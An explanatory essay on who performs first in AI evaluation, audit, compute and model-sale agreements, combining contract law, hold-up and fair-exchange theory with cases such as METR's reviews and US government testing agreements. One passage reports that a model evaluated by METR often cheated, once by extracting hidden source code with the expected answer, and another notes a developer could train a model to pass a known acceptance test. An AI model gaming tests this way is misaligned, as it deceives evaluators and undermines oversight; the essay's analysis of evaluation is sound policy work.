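# Who performs first in AI development agreements: evaluation access, audit rights, compute and model transfers

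## What is being exchanged, and why does the order matter?

Companies that train and release AI models ("developers") trade in things that are hard to check and hard to take back. They open unreleased models to outside testers, let auditors read internal records, contract for years of computing capacity, and license or sell the models themselves. Each of these agreements has an order of performance: one party must do its part first, and the other doesn't have to act until some condition is met. People buying a kettle seldom think about this order, because the shop will take back a faulty kettle and a court can make a customer pay. A developer that has handed over a model, or an evaluator (an outside body that tests models and reports its findings) that has spent weeks on a test, may have no such remedy. The order then largely determines who bears the loss if the other side fails to deliver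 what it promised.

One example is METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, needed the model before it could report anything, and OpenAI wanted some assurance about the report before it let outsiders see confidential material. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams required review and approval of the published text. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model), a second version that METR describes as "railfree", and the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning it generates while working toward an answer. METR then ran its tests and wrote its report, and OpenAI reviewed the text before METR published it.

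At first OpenAI bore the risk, because it could not take back what METR had seen. By the end METR bore it, because it had done the work and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR writes that the two had an informal understanding that the review covered only confidentiality and intellectual property, and that METR changed none of its conclusions. The understanding held, but METR still told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had that power over the text.

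### Conditions, proof and security

In contract law, a condition is an uncertain event that must occur before a party's duty falls due, so the passage of thirty days is not a condition. The definition comes from section 224 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of US contract law, which is not a statute but which judges often cite. Open Casebook's *Breach* reprints the section with the drafters' comments.

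Failing to meet a condition is not a breach unless the party also promised to meet it. In the drafters' example, a cargo owner agrees to pay freight on condition that the ship sails directly to Portsmouth, and the ship puts into another port on the way. The cargo owner owes no freight, but he has no claim against the shipowner unless the shipowner also promised to sail direct. The same can happen in an evaluation agreement. If access is only a condition of the evaluator's duty to report, a developer that withholds access breaks no promise, and the public gets no report.

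Courts enforce express conditions strictly. In *Oppenheimer & Co. v. Oppenheim, Appel, Dixon & Co.*, a sublease depended on delivery of the landlord's written consent by 25 February 1987. The plaintiff's lawyer telephoned that day to say the landlord had agreed, but the written consent arrived 23 days late. A jury found substantial performance and awarded $1.2 million, but New York's highest court threw out the award in 1995. A precisely drafted condition is therefore good protection for the party whose duty depends on it.

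That protection applies only where the obstruction is itself a breach, which matters wherever a developer controls the test. A builder whose pay depends on a certificate from the owner's architect can recover the price if the owner colludes with the architect to refuse it. But a party may have accepted the risk in advance, as METR did in the pilot that led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies in that pilot could withdraw silently, for any reason, until they approved the use of their non-public information.

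A condition is also useful only to the extent that the parties can tell whether it has occurred. An event is observable if both parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court or another neutral party. METR's measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate how a result can be observable but hard to verify. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these numbers robust. If a contract released a payment once the horizon passed 24 hours, both parties could look at the same runs, but a judge would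 have no obvious way to choose among the figures unless the contract specified how to count cheating attempts.

Some facts are not even observable to the evaluator. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it relied on assurances from OpenAI, including that no direct training pressure had pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR stated that it had not independently verified these assurances and assumed they were true. Unlike OpenAI, METR was not in a position to know whether they were.

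Where proof is weak, parties fall back on security for performance, meaning anything a party would lose, or the other side could draw on, if that party broke the bargain. A familiar form is collateral, as in one of the Restatement's illustrations, where the seller of a business who will be paid over five years need not transfer it until the buyer pledges specified property. Evaluators have little collateral to offer. On its *Featured Research* page, METR says it accepts no compensation for its work with developers, who supply access and tokens (units of model usage), so it has no fee to lose. But it can lose future access, which therefore serves as security held by the developer. METR acknowledged that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected which redactions it resisted.

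### The order courts supply when the contract has none

If the parties have not chosen an order, courts apply a default. Under section 234 of the Restatement, performances that can be exchanged simultaneously are due simultaneously, unless the contract's language or the circumstances indicate otherwise. Trans-Lex's *Principle of simultaneous performance; right to withhold performance* (2016) describes the same default in international commercial law. Simultaneous exchange protects both parties about equally, because neither extends credit and each can withhold its own performance until the other delivers.

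Often the two sides cannot perform at the same time. Page, in *The Law Of Contracts*, reasons that if one performance takes a considerable time and the other is instantaneous, they cannot be concurrent, so where each depends on the other, one has to come first in whole or in part. Section 234 puts the slower one first. In an example from LawShelf's *Order of Performance*, Picasso agrees to paint Michelangelo's house and must finish before he is paid. This protects Michelangelo from paying for unfinished work, but Picasso has to finance the job. Contractors soften the rule with tranches, which are instalments that fall due when a stated step is complete. UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade-law commission, describes a contract for an industrial installation in which 30 per cent of the price fell due at the start of assembly, 30 per cent at its end, and the last 10 per cent after satisfactory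 start-up.

Sales of goods have a further rule, because a buyer who pays on delivery may be paying for worthless goods. Section 2-513 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that each US state enacts for itself, entitles the buyer to inspect the goods before payment or acceptance, at any reasonable place and time and in any reasonable manner. The Maine Legislature's *Buyer's right to inspection of goods* and the New York State Senate's *Buyer's Right to Inspection of Goods* (2014) use the same wording. The buyer pays for the inspection but can recover the cost from the seller if the goods do not conform and the buyer rejects them.

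For cross-border sales, the equivalent rule is Article 58 of the United Nations sales convention (CISG-online, *Art. 58 CISG*). The seller may refuse to hand over the goods until the buyer pays, and the buyer need not pay until he has had an opportunity to examine them, unless the agreed procedure for delivery or payment rules that out. According to UNCITRAL's 2004 digest of cases on the article, the seller need not give credit unless the parties have specifically agreed to it. The default order is therefore examination, payment, then handover, so neither side has to trust the other for long.

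The inspection rules cover goods. An evaluation agreement is not a sale, and a licence to run a model is not plainly one either, so drafters should not count on a court to fill the gap with these rules. The rule that the slower performance comes first also fits evaluation badly. Testing takes weeks and granting access takes minutes, so the rule would put the evaluator first, but the evaluator cannot begin until the developer grants access. The developer therefore has to perform first, and if it also holds a right of approval, it acts again at the end.

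### Why AI models strain these rules

The defaults work well for steel or grain because a buyer can send the goods back and learns little of value by examining them, and because the goods stay the same between inspection and delivery. AI models differ on each point.

**A copied model cannot be returned.** A trained model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that anyone with suitable hardware and a usable copy can run. A buyer who rejects steel can send it back, but a buyer who rejects a model can only delete the file and promise that no copy remains, and the seller has no easy way to check. A refund returns the buyer's money but does not assure the seller that the model is gone. This is one reason developers prefer to give testers access through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model running on the developer's machines. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol this way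 and kept the weights.

Releasing the weights to everyone removes that option, so more of the checking has to come earlier. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it in areas such as biology and hacking. Because this took so many resources, OpenAI invited outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks rather than repeat the work. Their recommendations could still change the study at that stage, before publication made the model impossible to recall.

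**Inspection itself passes on valuable knowledge.** Economists call this the disclosure problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. The company instead gives evaluators deep access, which exposes the information to fewer people but does not remove the problem. In Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with past dealings says that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions.

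The developer also does not know what it will get in return for the knowledge. Anthropic shared non-public material with METR for a review of part of its February 2026 risk report, and in the review, published in May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A right to redact stated kinds of information before publication lets a developer keep secrets from the public, but not from the evaluator, who has already read them. Redaction also leaves readers unsure what is missing, and METR has sought terms that let it tell them when a redaction matters.

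**The model keeps changing.** Developers continue to train and adjust a model while outsiders examine it, and often have a successor under way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and assessed models as they stood on 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Sixteen weeks is reasonable for a careful review, but it is a long time in AI development, and the models METR tested may differ from those in use when the review appeared. METR had tried to allow for such changes in its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it projected capabilities six months ahead and warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or a large increase in computing power could break the trend.

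### Four exchanges

These pressures affect the main kinds of agreement differently. The table shows who usually performs first in each and what that party has at stake.

| Exchange | Who usually moves first | What that party risks | What protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation access for findings | The developer, which opens the model | Leaks of confidential information; unwelcome findings | Non-disclosure agreement; API access without the weights; review or redaction rights |
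| Inspection for assurance | The developer, which opens records, systems or staff | Outsiders learn trade secrets and may still decline to give the assurance | Limits on what inspectors see; confidentiality duties; narrow redaction rights |
| Computing capacity for money or shares | The compute provider, which pays for chips and buildings before most of the money arrives | The customer cannot pay, or no longer needs the capacity | Prepayment; minimum-purchase commitments; capacity or shares released in tranches |
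| Models for money | The buyer, which pays at least part of the price before it receives the weights | The model performs worse than the seller promised, or differs from the one the buyer tried | Trial through an API; staged payment; escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the weights until an agreed event |

Evaluators have published a good deal about their terms of access to models and records. Compute contracts and model sales are mostly private, so the rows on them give the likely order, inferred from each side's exposure. An exception would be a cloud company that doubts its customer's ability to pay and wants cash before it builds anything.

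The party that performs second is also at risk. Once a provider has built a data centre to one customer's specification, that customer can press for a lower price, knowing that the provider would struggle to find another customer. Likewise, a provider can demand a higher price from a developer that has planned its next training run around that provider. Economists call this hold-up: one side uses the other's sunk costs or dependence to extract better terms after they have made the deal.

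## What does theory say about trading when performance is hard to check?

Economists and computer scientists have both studied trades in which nobody can rely on a court, and one example is enough to compare their results. A customer agrees to pay 100 (say, in thousands of dollars) for an AI model that costs the developer 60 to deliver and is worth 150 to the customer. If both sides perform, the developer gains 40 and the customer gains 50. For now, suppose that no court will enforce the deal and that the two sides will never trade again.

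If the customer pays first, the developer can gain 60 by keeping the payment without delivering, ending up with 100 instead of 40. If the developer delivers first, the customer can gain 100 by keeping both the model and the money, ending up with 150 instead of 50. Both sides can foresee this before they sign, so neither wants to go first, and they lose a trade that would have made them 90 better off in total.

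By cheating, the developer would save its cost of delivery and the customer would save the price. Since a developer won't agree to a price below its cost, the customer always has at least as much to gain from cheating. This is a reason for the customer to pay first, because keeping the developer honest takes less security. But the argument assumes that the customer can tell whether it received the model it paid for.

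### Splitting the trade into steps

Now suppose the two sides divide the trade into ten equal steps. At each step the customer pays 10, and the developer then delivers a tenth of the value, which costs it 6 and is worth 15 to the customer. If the developer cheats at any step, it saves only 6, and the customer loses at most the 10 it has just paid. Cheating also ends the trade, so the developer gives up a profit of 4 on every remaining step. At the seventh step, cheating would save the developer 6 but lose it 12 in future profit, so it does better by delivering.

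But nothing follows the tenth step, so the developer saves 6 by not delivering and loses nothing. The customer can foresee this and won't make the tenth payment, which makes the ninth step the last one. The same reasoning then applies to the ninth step, the eighth, and so on back to the first, so a trade with a known last step unravels however small the steps are.

The trade does not unravel if the developer would lose something worth at least 6, such as a deposit or a later contract, by cheating on the last step. It then delivers the tenth part, and it also delivers the earlier parts, because by cheating on one of them it would lose the same stake plus the remaining profit. The unsplit trade would need a stake of 60, so splitting cuts the required security to a tenth but does not remove the need for it.

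The examples so far assume that the customer notices at once when nothing arrives. With an AI model, the developer is more likely to cheat by delivering a cheaper model that resembles the promised one. Suppose this substitute costs the developer nothing and the customer catches it 30% of the time. A forfeit then costs a cheating developer only 30% of its face value on average, so it has to be 200, twice the price of the model, to offset a saving of 60. In the split trade, a forfeit of 20 is enough to offset the saving of 6.

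The figure of 20 assumes that the customer checks after every step and stops trading as soon as it catches a substitute. If it checks only once, at the end, the developer can cheat on all ten steps and save the full 60, and the forfeit goes back up to 200.

| Arrangement, with the customer paying first | What cheating saves the developer | Forfeit needed if every check works | Forfeit needed if a check catches 30% |
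|---|---|---|---|
| One trade | 60 | 60 | 200 |
| Ten steps, with a check after each | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Ten steps, with one check at the end | 60 | 60 | 200 |

Checks can also reject honest deliveries. If the customer's test rejects 5% of honest deliveries and 30% of dishonest ones, cheating raises the chance of losing the forfeit by only 25 percentage points, so the single trade needs a forfeit of 240. An honest developer would lose that 240 in one trade out of twenty, which averages 12 per trade out of its profit of 40. False alarms at this rate are plausible in a contract that depends on a capability score as unsettled as METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

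### Trading again next year

Many business relationships have no known last step. Suppose the customer pays 100 first in every round and never buys again once it catches the developer cheating. How much the developer cares about later rounds depends on its discount factor, *d*, which is the value today of one unit of profit from the next round. It is below 1 because people prefer money sooner and because the next round may never happen. An honest developer can look forward to profits worth 40*d* + 40*d*² + 40*d*³ and so on, a sum that comes to 40*d*/(1 − *d*). It will deliver if that sum is at least as large as the 60 it could save by cheating:

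40*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 60, so *d* ≥ 0.6.

A developer that doesn't mind waiting would therefore have to think each time that another round is at least 60% likely. If the developer delivered first, the customer would have to give up a one-time gain of 100 to keep earning 50 a round, which requires a discount factor of at least about 0.67. Payment first is again slightly easier to sustain. Weak checking raises the required discount factor much more. If the customer catches only 30% of substitutes, the developer's has to be at least about 0.83.

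Splitting also helps here because it shortens the wait. In the ten-step version, the developer weighs a saving of 6 against a profit of 4 per step, so the threshold is still 0.6. But if a developer values next year's profit at only 30% of this year's, it values next month's at about 90% of this month's, so it would cheat on yearly contracts but keep to monthly ones.

This argument assumes that every round is the same size, which is unrealistic for AI development. If the developer could gain 600 by cheating on a single model while later rounds still brought 40 each, the threshold would rise to about 0.94. A long record of good behaviour on small deals is therefore weak evidence of how a company will behave on a much larger one. A company also has little reason to value later rounds if it is close to bankruptcy, or if it expects its next model to put it so far ahead that it no longer needs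 the other side.

### Weights come all at once

Splitting worked because a tenth of the trade cost the developer 6 and gave the customer 15. Weights can't be split this way because nine tenths of a weights file won't run as the promised model. The customer gets almost nothing from the first nine instalments and nearly all of the 150 from the last. Arrow (1959, in print 1962) treated information in general as indivisible. The developer's cost also comes at the end, because copying a file costs little and the 60 is mostly what the developer loses once someone else has a working copy, including lost sales and the risk of a leak.

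Changing the payment schedule doesn't help, because one side can always gain at least 60 by breaking the agreement. If the customer pays the full price before the last piece arrives, the developer saves 60 by withholding it. If the customer holds back part of the price until it has the last piece, the developer will send that piece only if the unpaid part is at least 60, and then the customer gains at least 60 by not paying. The developer could also demand a higher price at the last moment, because the last piece is worth 150 to a customer who already holds the rest.

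Access sold by time or by query can be divided into parts. A month of API access is useful on its own, and each query costs the developer something and gives the customer something. A customer who pays 10 at the start of each month risks only 10 at a time, even if the whole contract is worth 100. In an evaluation agreement, only the developer's side can be divided this way. The developer can open a model to an evaluator week by week, but the evaluator's conclusion usually arrives all at once at the end. If the developer also has a right to approve the report, as OpenAI had with METR's, its largest temptation, to withhold approval, comes at the end too.

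### Hold-up and hostages

*Fair Exchange*, a computer-science survey by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, lists among the advantages of paying per use that the customer need not tie itself to one provider. That advantage shrinks once the customer adapts its business to the model. Suppose a customer plans to buy ten months of access at 10 a month and spends 20 in the first month rebuilding its software around the model. A rival offers an equally good model on the same terms, but switching would mean spending another 20 on rebuilding. After the first month, the developer can raise its price for the remaining nine months from 90 to as much as 110, because switching would also cost 110. If the customer originally expected to gain 30 from the deal, it would gain only 10 at the higher price.

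The classic account of hold-up is Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. They call the 20 an appropriable quasi-rent, the part of an asset's value that the other side can seize because the asset is worth less in any other use. Competition before the contract gives limited protection, because the customer could choose among several developers before it spent the 20 but had only one practical supplier afterwards. The economist Williamson (1985) called this change the fundamental transformation.

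Klein and colleagues argue that as assets become more specialised, the cost of writing adequate contracts rises faster than the cost of putting both sides under one owner. That would explain why companies buy their suppliers. Their best-known case is General Motors, which eventually bought Fisher Body, the maker of its car bodies. Klein returned to the case ten years later in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988).

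Common ownership is unavailable where the buyer needs an independent supplier. A developer could end every dispute with an evaluator by buying it, but would then lose the outside evaluation. Companies that trade computing capacity can use joint ownership, another proposed solution, and some compute deals grant shares in stages. Lock-in may matter less for models than for car-body plants, because models age quickly. A customer will still switch to a new model worth 30 more to it if switching costs 20.

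Another answer is a hostage, which in this literature means something valuable that one side puts at risk to make its promise believable. The forfeits of 6, 20, 60 and 200 above are all hostages. A good hostage is also worth much less to the side that holds it than to the side that gave it up. If the developer deposits 60 in cash with the customer, the developer has a reason to deliver, but the customer has a reason to claim falsely that the model never came. Having a neutral party hold the deposit avoids this problem, as does staking an asset the customer can't use, such as the developer's reputation with other buyers.

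Future access, the main thing an evaluator stands to lose, meets only part of this test. The developer can't spend that access, so it has no reason to take it for its own sake. But the developer may lose little by refusing to work with the evaluator again, and nobody can easily check why it refused. The evaluator may lose access because it leaked a secret, which the hostage is meant to deter, or because it published an unwelcome finding. METR has admitted that its relationships with companies affected which redactions it resisted, as one would expect if the developer can seize the hostage for any reason.

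### Contracts with gaps

In principle, a contract could prevent hold-up by fixing the price in every situation, but in practice the parties can't describe the situations well enough. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) studies contracts with such gaps. According to one version of its summary, the parties may be unable to describe a situation in enough detail for an outsider, such as a court, to verify later that it occurred.

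Suppose the model in the example could turn out good and be worth 150 to the customer, or bad and be worth 80. The parties want a price of 100 for a good model and 70 for a bad one. Both can see which they have, but a judge can't. The customer will always claim the model is bad and the developer will always claim it is good, so the two prices are useless. If they set a single price of 100, the customer will refuse a bad model, because it would lose 20. Yet delivering a bad model costs the developer 60 and brings the customer 80, so both sides gain if they renegotiate to a price between 60 and 80.

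The contract can include a procedure for revising the price. Hart and Moore conclude that such procedures face severe limits, because the two sides can always cancel the original contract and sign a new one. Suppose the contract tries to keep both sides reasonable by requiring the developer to delete the model if they can't agree on a price. Deleting the model would destroy something they could both profit from, so they will cancel the clause instead. Both sides know this when they sign, so the threat has little effect. The limits matter most when one side has to invest early. A developer that would otherwise spend an extra 10 on improving the model won't do so if it expects the customer to capture most of the benefit in later bargaining.

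Renegotiation causes a different problem when a condition protects people outside the contract. Suppose a customer owes payment only after the model passes a safety test, and the model fails. The customer may still value the model at 120, and both companies gain by waiving the test, but the people it protects have no say. A safety condition is much harder to waive if the waiver needs the consent of someone who does not profit from the sale, such as a regulator.

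In this example, both parties know everything that the judge doesn't. AI developers and the companies and evaluators they deal with often aren't equally informed. METR, for instance, had to rely on OpenAI's account of how it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Renegotiation is less reliable when only one side knows the facts. A developer that offers a discount may be revealing a defect whose size the customer can't judge, so the two may fail to agree even when a deal would benefit both.

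### Paying to find out

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a setting in which each person's income is known only to that person unless someone pays to verify it.

Suppose the customer pays 100 for the model but is entitled to a discount of 30 if it performs badly inside the customer's own systems, where the developer can't look. Without a check, the customer will always claim the discount. A check costs 20, so checking every sale would use up a large part of the 90 that the two sides gain from the trade. They can do better by checking only when the customer asks for the discount. A customer who makes a false claim then gains nothing, since the check exposes it. If the model performs badly one time in ten, the average cost of checking falls to 2 per sale.

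Ordinary debt works the same way. The borrower repays a fixed sum, and the lender investigates only if the borrower says it can't pay. Townsend offers costly verification as one explanation for why simple debt is so common, even though in theory lenders and borrowers would prefer contracts that adjust to circumstances.

The scheme works because the party with the hidden information must make a claim to get its discount, and that claim triggers the check. Developers usually have no such incentive to report safety problems. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability gets no discount for reporting it, and if it keeps quiet, nothing triggers an inspection. Checks that depend on a claim will miss the capability, so an evaluator would need scheduled or random inspections, and would have to pay for many that find nothing.

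Two of Townsend's other assumptions are doubtful here. In his model, whoever pays for verification learns the truth, but METR's review of Anthropic's automated R&D risks ended in a judgement of what was plausible. Besides the inspector's fee, verification also requires an honest developer to reveal trade secrets to prove it is honest.

### Selling a secret

Arrow's essay is best known for this problem of disclosure. A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until it has the information, and by then it has no reason to pay. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, states the paradox more strongly, arguing that demand for undisclosed information is undefined. In the running example, the developer could persuade the customer that the model is worth 150 by explaining exactly how it was trained, but a capable customer might then train a similar one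 itself.

The paradox affects some parts of an AI deal more than others. Selling access to a model mostly avoids it, because a customer can try the model through an API and learn how good it is without learning how it works. The paradox does apply to selling a training method, because describing the method gives it away. Evaluating a company's safety practices is more like selling a training method, because the evaluator has to see the practices to judge them.

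Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, found that the seller of a secret can do better than the paradox suggests. In their model, even an inventor with little money, whose invention is valuable, easy to copy and not protected by any property right, can expect to capture a sizable share of its market value. The inventor can agree on a price before revealing the invention, with payment depending on how it turns out, or reveal it first and bargain afterwards.

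The reason is that the buyer doesn't want its competitors to have the invention too. Suppose a training method is worth 150 to a company that alone has it, and 50 to each of two companies that share it. After the first company has learned the method, it would still pay up to 100 to keep the inventor from telling the second. It can also make the payments depend on the rival not obtaining the method, which gives the inventor a lasting reason to stay quiet.

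This might describe a small start-up selling a training technique to a large laboratory, though the start-up would also have trade-secret law and a non-disclosure agreement to protect it. It doesn't describe a developer opening its records to an evaluator, because the evaluator makes no profit from being the only one to know and so has no reason to pay for silence. The developer would also hurt itself by threatening to tell a rival. If the knowledge is dangerous, such as how to remove a model's safeguards, the threat would itself harm people outside the bargain. Developers who show their secrets to evaluators therefore rely on confidentiality duties and redaction rights, even though these bring no payment for the secret.

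### When the exchange needs a third party

Computer scientists call the problem in the running example fair exchange. *FairSwap* (2018), which presents a scheme for selling digital files, describes a buyer and seller who don't trust each other, so neither will go first. They want either the seller to be paid and the buyer to have a valid file, or no trade at all. Pagnia and colleagues break this down into three requirements. If both sides follow the rules, want the trade to go ahead and offer what they described, each gets the other's item. A side that follows the rules always learns eventually whether the trade succeeded or failed. If one side cheats, an honest participant neither gains nor loses anything valuable.

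Without further assumptions, no procedure can meet these requirements unless the parties have a trusted third party. Even and Yacobi proved a version of this for contract signing in 1980, and Pagnia and Gärtner proved one for fair exchange in 1999. At the start, neither side can obtain the other's item, and at the end both can, so some message must be the first to give one side everything it needs. Sending that message doesn't help the sender obtain the other item, so the recipient can stop and leave the sender without it. This is the last-step problem again, but the conclusion is stronger because the computer scientists allow for a participant that cheats even when it loses by doing so. In the economic version, the developer cheats only when it gains from cheating, so a stake of 6 is enough to make it deliver.

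The simplest solution is for both sides to send their items to the third party, which checks them and forwards each to the other side. In the example, it would hold the 100 and the model until it had checked both, then release them. The drawback is that the third party has to take part in every trade.

Later designs call on the third party only when something goes wrong. In *A fair protocol for signing contracts*, a judge settles disputes with a simple calculation, and if both signers are honest, they never need the judge. The protocol does not aim for perfect fairness, but if one side has obtained the other's signature, the other can obtain the first side's signature with probability close to 1. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol on the same principle for signatures that represent items of value, such as an electronic cheque or an airline ticket. Either side can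 force a fair and timely end to the exchange without the other's cooperation.

A method from Pagnia and colleagues shows how such a design could work for a model. Before the sale, the developer sends a copy to the third party, which checks it, encrypts it, and signs the encrypted version and a description. The developer passes the encrypted version and the signature to the customer, the customer pays, and the developer sends the key. If the key doesn't come, the customer proves that it paid, and the third party decrypts the model. The developer's temptation to withhold the model falls from 60 to zero, since the customer will get it anyway. Escrow of a model's weights relies on the same idea.

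The result assumes that somebody can check the item against its description. This is easy for a well-known file, because a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the file's contents) shows whether the copy is exact. Pagnia and colleagues point out that a promise like "high performance" is too vague to check formally. A third party can confirm that the customer received a particular model, but not that the model is worth 150. A seller can exploit even a precise test. In one of their examples, a buyer wants a text that contains certain keywords, and a seller who knows how the buyer will check writes a worthless text that contains all of them. A developer that knows the acceptance test for a model can likewise train the model to pass it.

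A third party also can't recall a copied model, although many payment systems let a bank cancel a payment for a few weeks. Compensation is an imperfect substitute, because a customer might receive the model, claim that it didn't, and collect a refund of 100, which would leave it 150 ahead instead of 50. By contrast, the developer can revoke API access alone at any time, and Pagnia and colleagues hold that the exchange of an item one party can revoke by itself can never count as fair. Monthly payment doesn't make the exchange fair, but it limits the customer's loss to a month's fee plus whatever it spent adapting to the model.

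The third party also has to be trustworthy. If it holds both the payment and the model, it has 100 in cash and a model worth 150 to the customer, which is more than either side could gain by cheating the other. In another method from *Fair Exchange*, the developer encrypts the model and deposits only the key, so the third party never has the model. But then the third party can't be sure that the key opens a working model. If the customer decrypts the file and finds garbage, the third party can show that the developer cheated, but it can't supply the model.

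## How is a model opened to outside testers before release?

In a pre-deployment evaluation, an outside party tests a model before the public can use it. Developers and evaluators have published many results from these tests but few of the contracts behind them. This section therefore bases the usual order of steps on evaluators' accounts, government announcements and industry guidance, such as a report on third-party assessments by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

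| Step | What happens | Who can stop the process there |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality terms | The parties agree what the evaluator must keep secret and what it may publish | Either party, by not signing |
| Scope | They settle which risks to test, on which versions, with what kind of access | Either party, though the developer decides what to offer |
| Security checks | The evaluator shows that it can protect the model and contain it during tests | The developer, by judging the protection inadequate |
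| Access | The developer opens a checkpoint, usually through an API | The developer, by withholding it |
| Testing window | The evaluator runs its tests | The developer, by cutting off access; the evaluator, by halting the tests |
| Draft findings | The evaluator writes up its results | The evaluator, if it thinks the evidence too weak to report |
| Developer's comments | The developer corrects errors and marks confidential material | The developer, if the contract requires its approval |
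| Publication | The evaluator publishes a report, or the developer summarises the results in its own safety document | Whichever party controls the text under the contract |
| Release | The developer makes the model available | The developer |

The scope of an evaluation determines much of what the evaluator can learn. In the Forum's account, developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them, and they share only the minimum information necessary. How much they share depends on the evaluator's task. An evaluator that confirms the developer's own results mostly needs documents, and perhaps enough access to repeat some tests. One that applies its own methods needs more time with the model. Some outsiders only fill gaps in the developer's expertise by designing tests for internal use, so they may have nothing to publish.

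The Forum also expects evaluators to show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. The evaluator now has to perform first, by building secure systems and accepting scrutiny of them without knowing how long it will have access. Much of this work is useful for other clients, but the evaluator cannot recover what it spends on one developer's particular requirements, and that developer can still offer a shorter access period afterwards.

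### Agreements with governments

Government evaluators work under agreements that developers sign voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the first two in the United States in August 2024, each with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes them as covering joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements.

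In May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to the announcement, the government can evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward, and do research with the developers. The agreements support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

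CAISI also states that developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers want these versions because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfill it, and testing the ordinary version would measure the refusal rather than the ability. Versions without safeguards are also among the most harmful for a developer to lose control of.

The announcement is much less than a contract and doesn't specify the length of the testing window, a deadline for handing over a model or rules for publishing the findings. Press accounts add background but few terms. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the priorities of the administration's AI Action Plan. It also notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Lawmakers had drafted bills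 to change that, but none had passed.

Calling these testing agreements voluntary may also overstate a developer's freedom to refuse. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement during a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A company in that position might hesitate to deny the government access to a model, even though no law requires it to agree.

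Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from many of the same developers, and in December 2024 it published a joint pre-deployment test with its US counterpart. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. AISI also tests safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and US institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details such as known weaknesses. Anthropic says the two institutes materially improved the security of its systems. These accounts do not give the contractual terms on which the developers admitted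 AISI.

A second US channel opened on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Access is subject to confidentiality, security and intellectual-property requirements.

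Under the order, the 30 days fall before release to "trusted partners", a selected group that gets the model early, so public release may come later still. Press reports tend to describe the 30 days as falling before public release. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still be within the limit. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that the original draft allowed up to 90 days and that companies had pushed for 14.

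*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met their deadline of 1 August but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would use the framework. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, act as independent assessors.

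### Does release wait for the evaluator's approval?

No publicly known agreement requires an evaluator to approve a model before release. This is clearest for the federal framework, because section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety campaign group, responded to the order by calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases.

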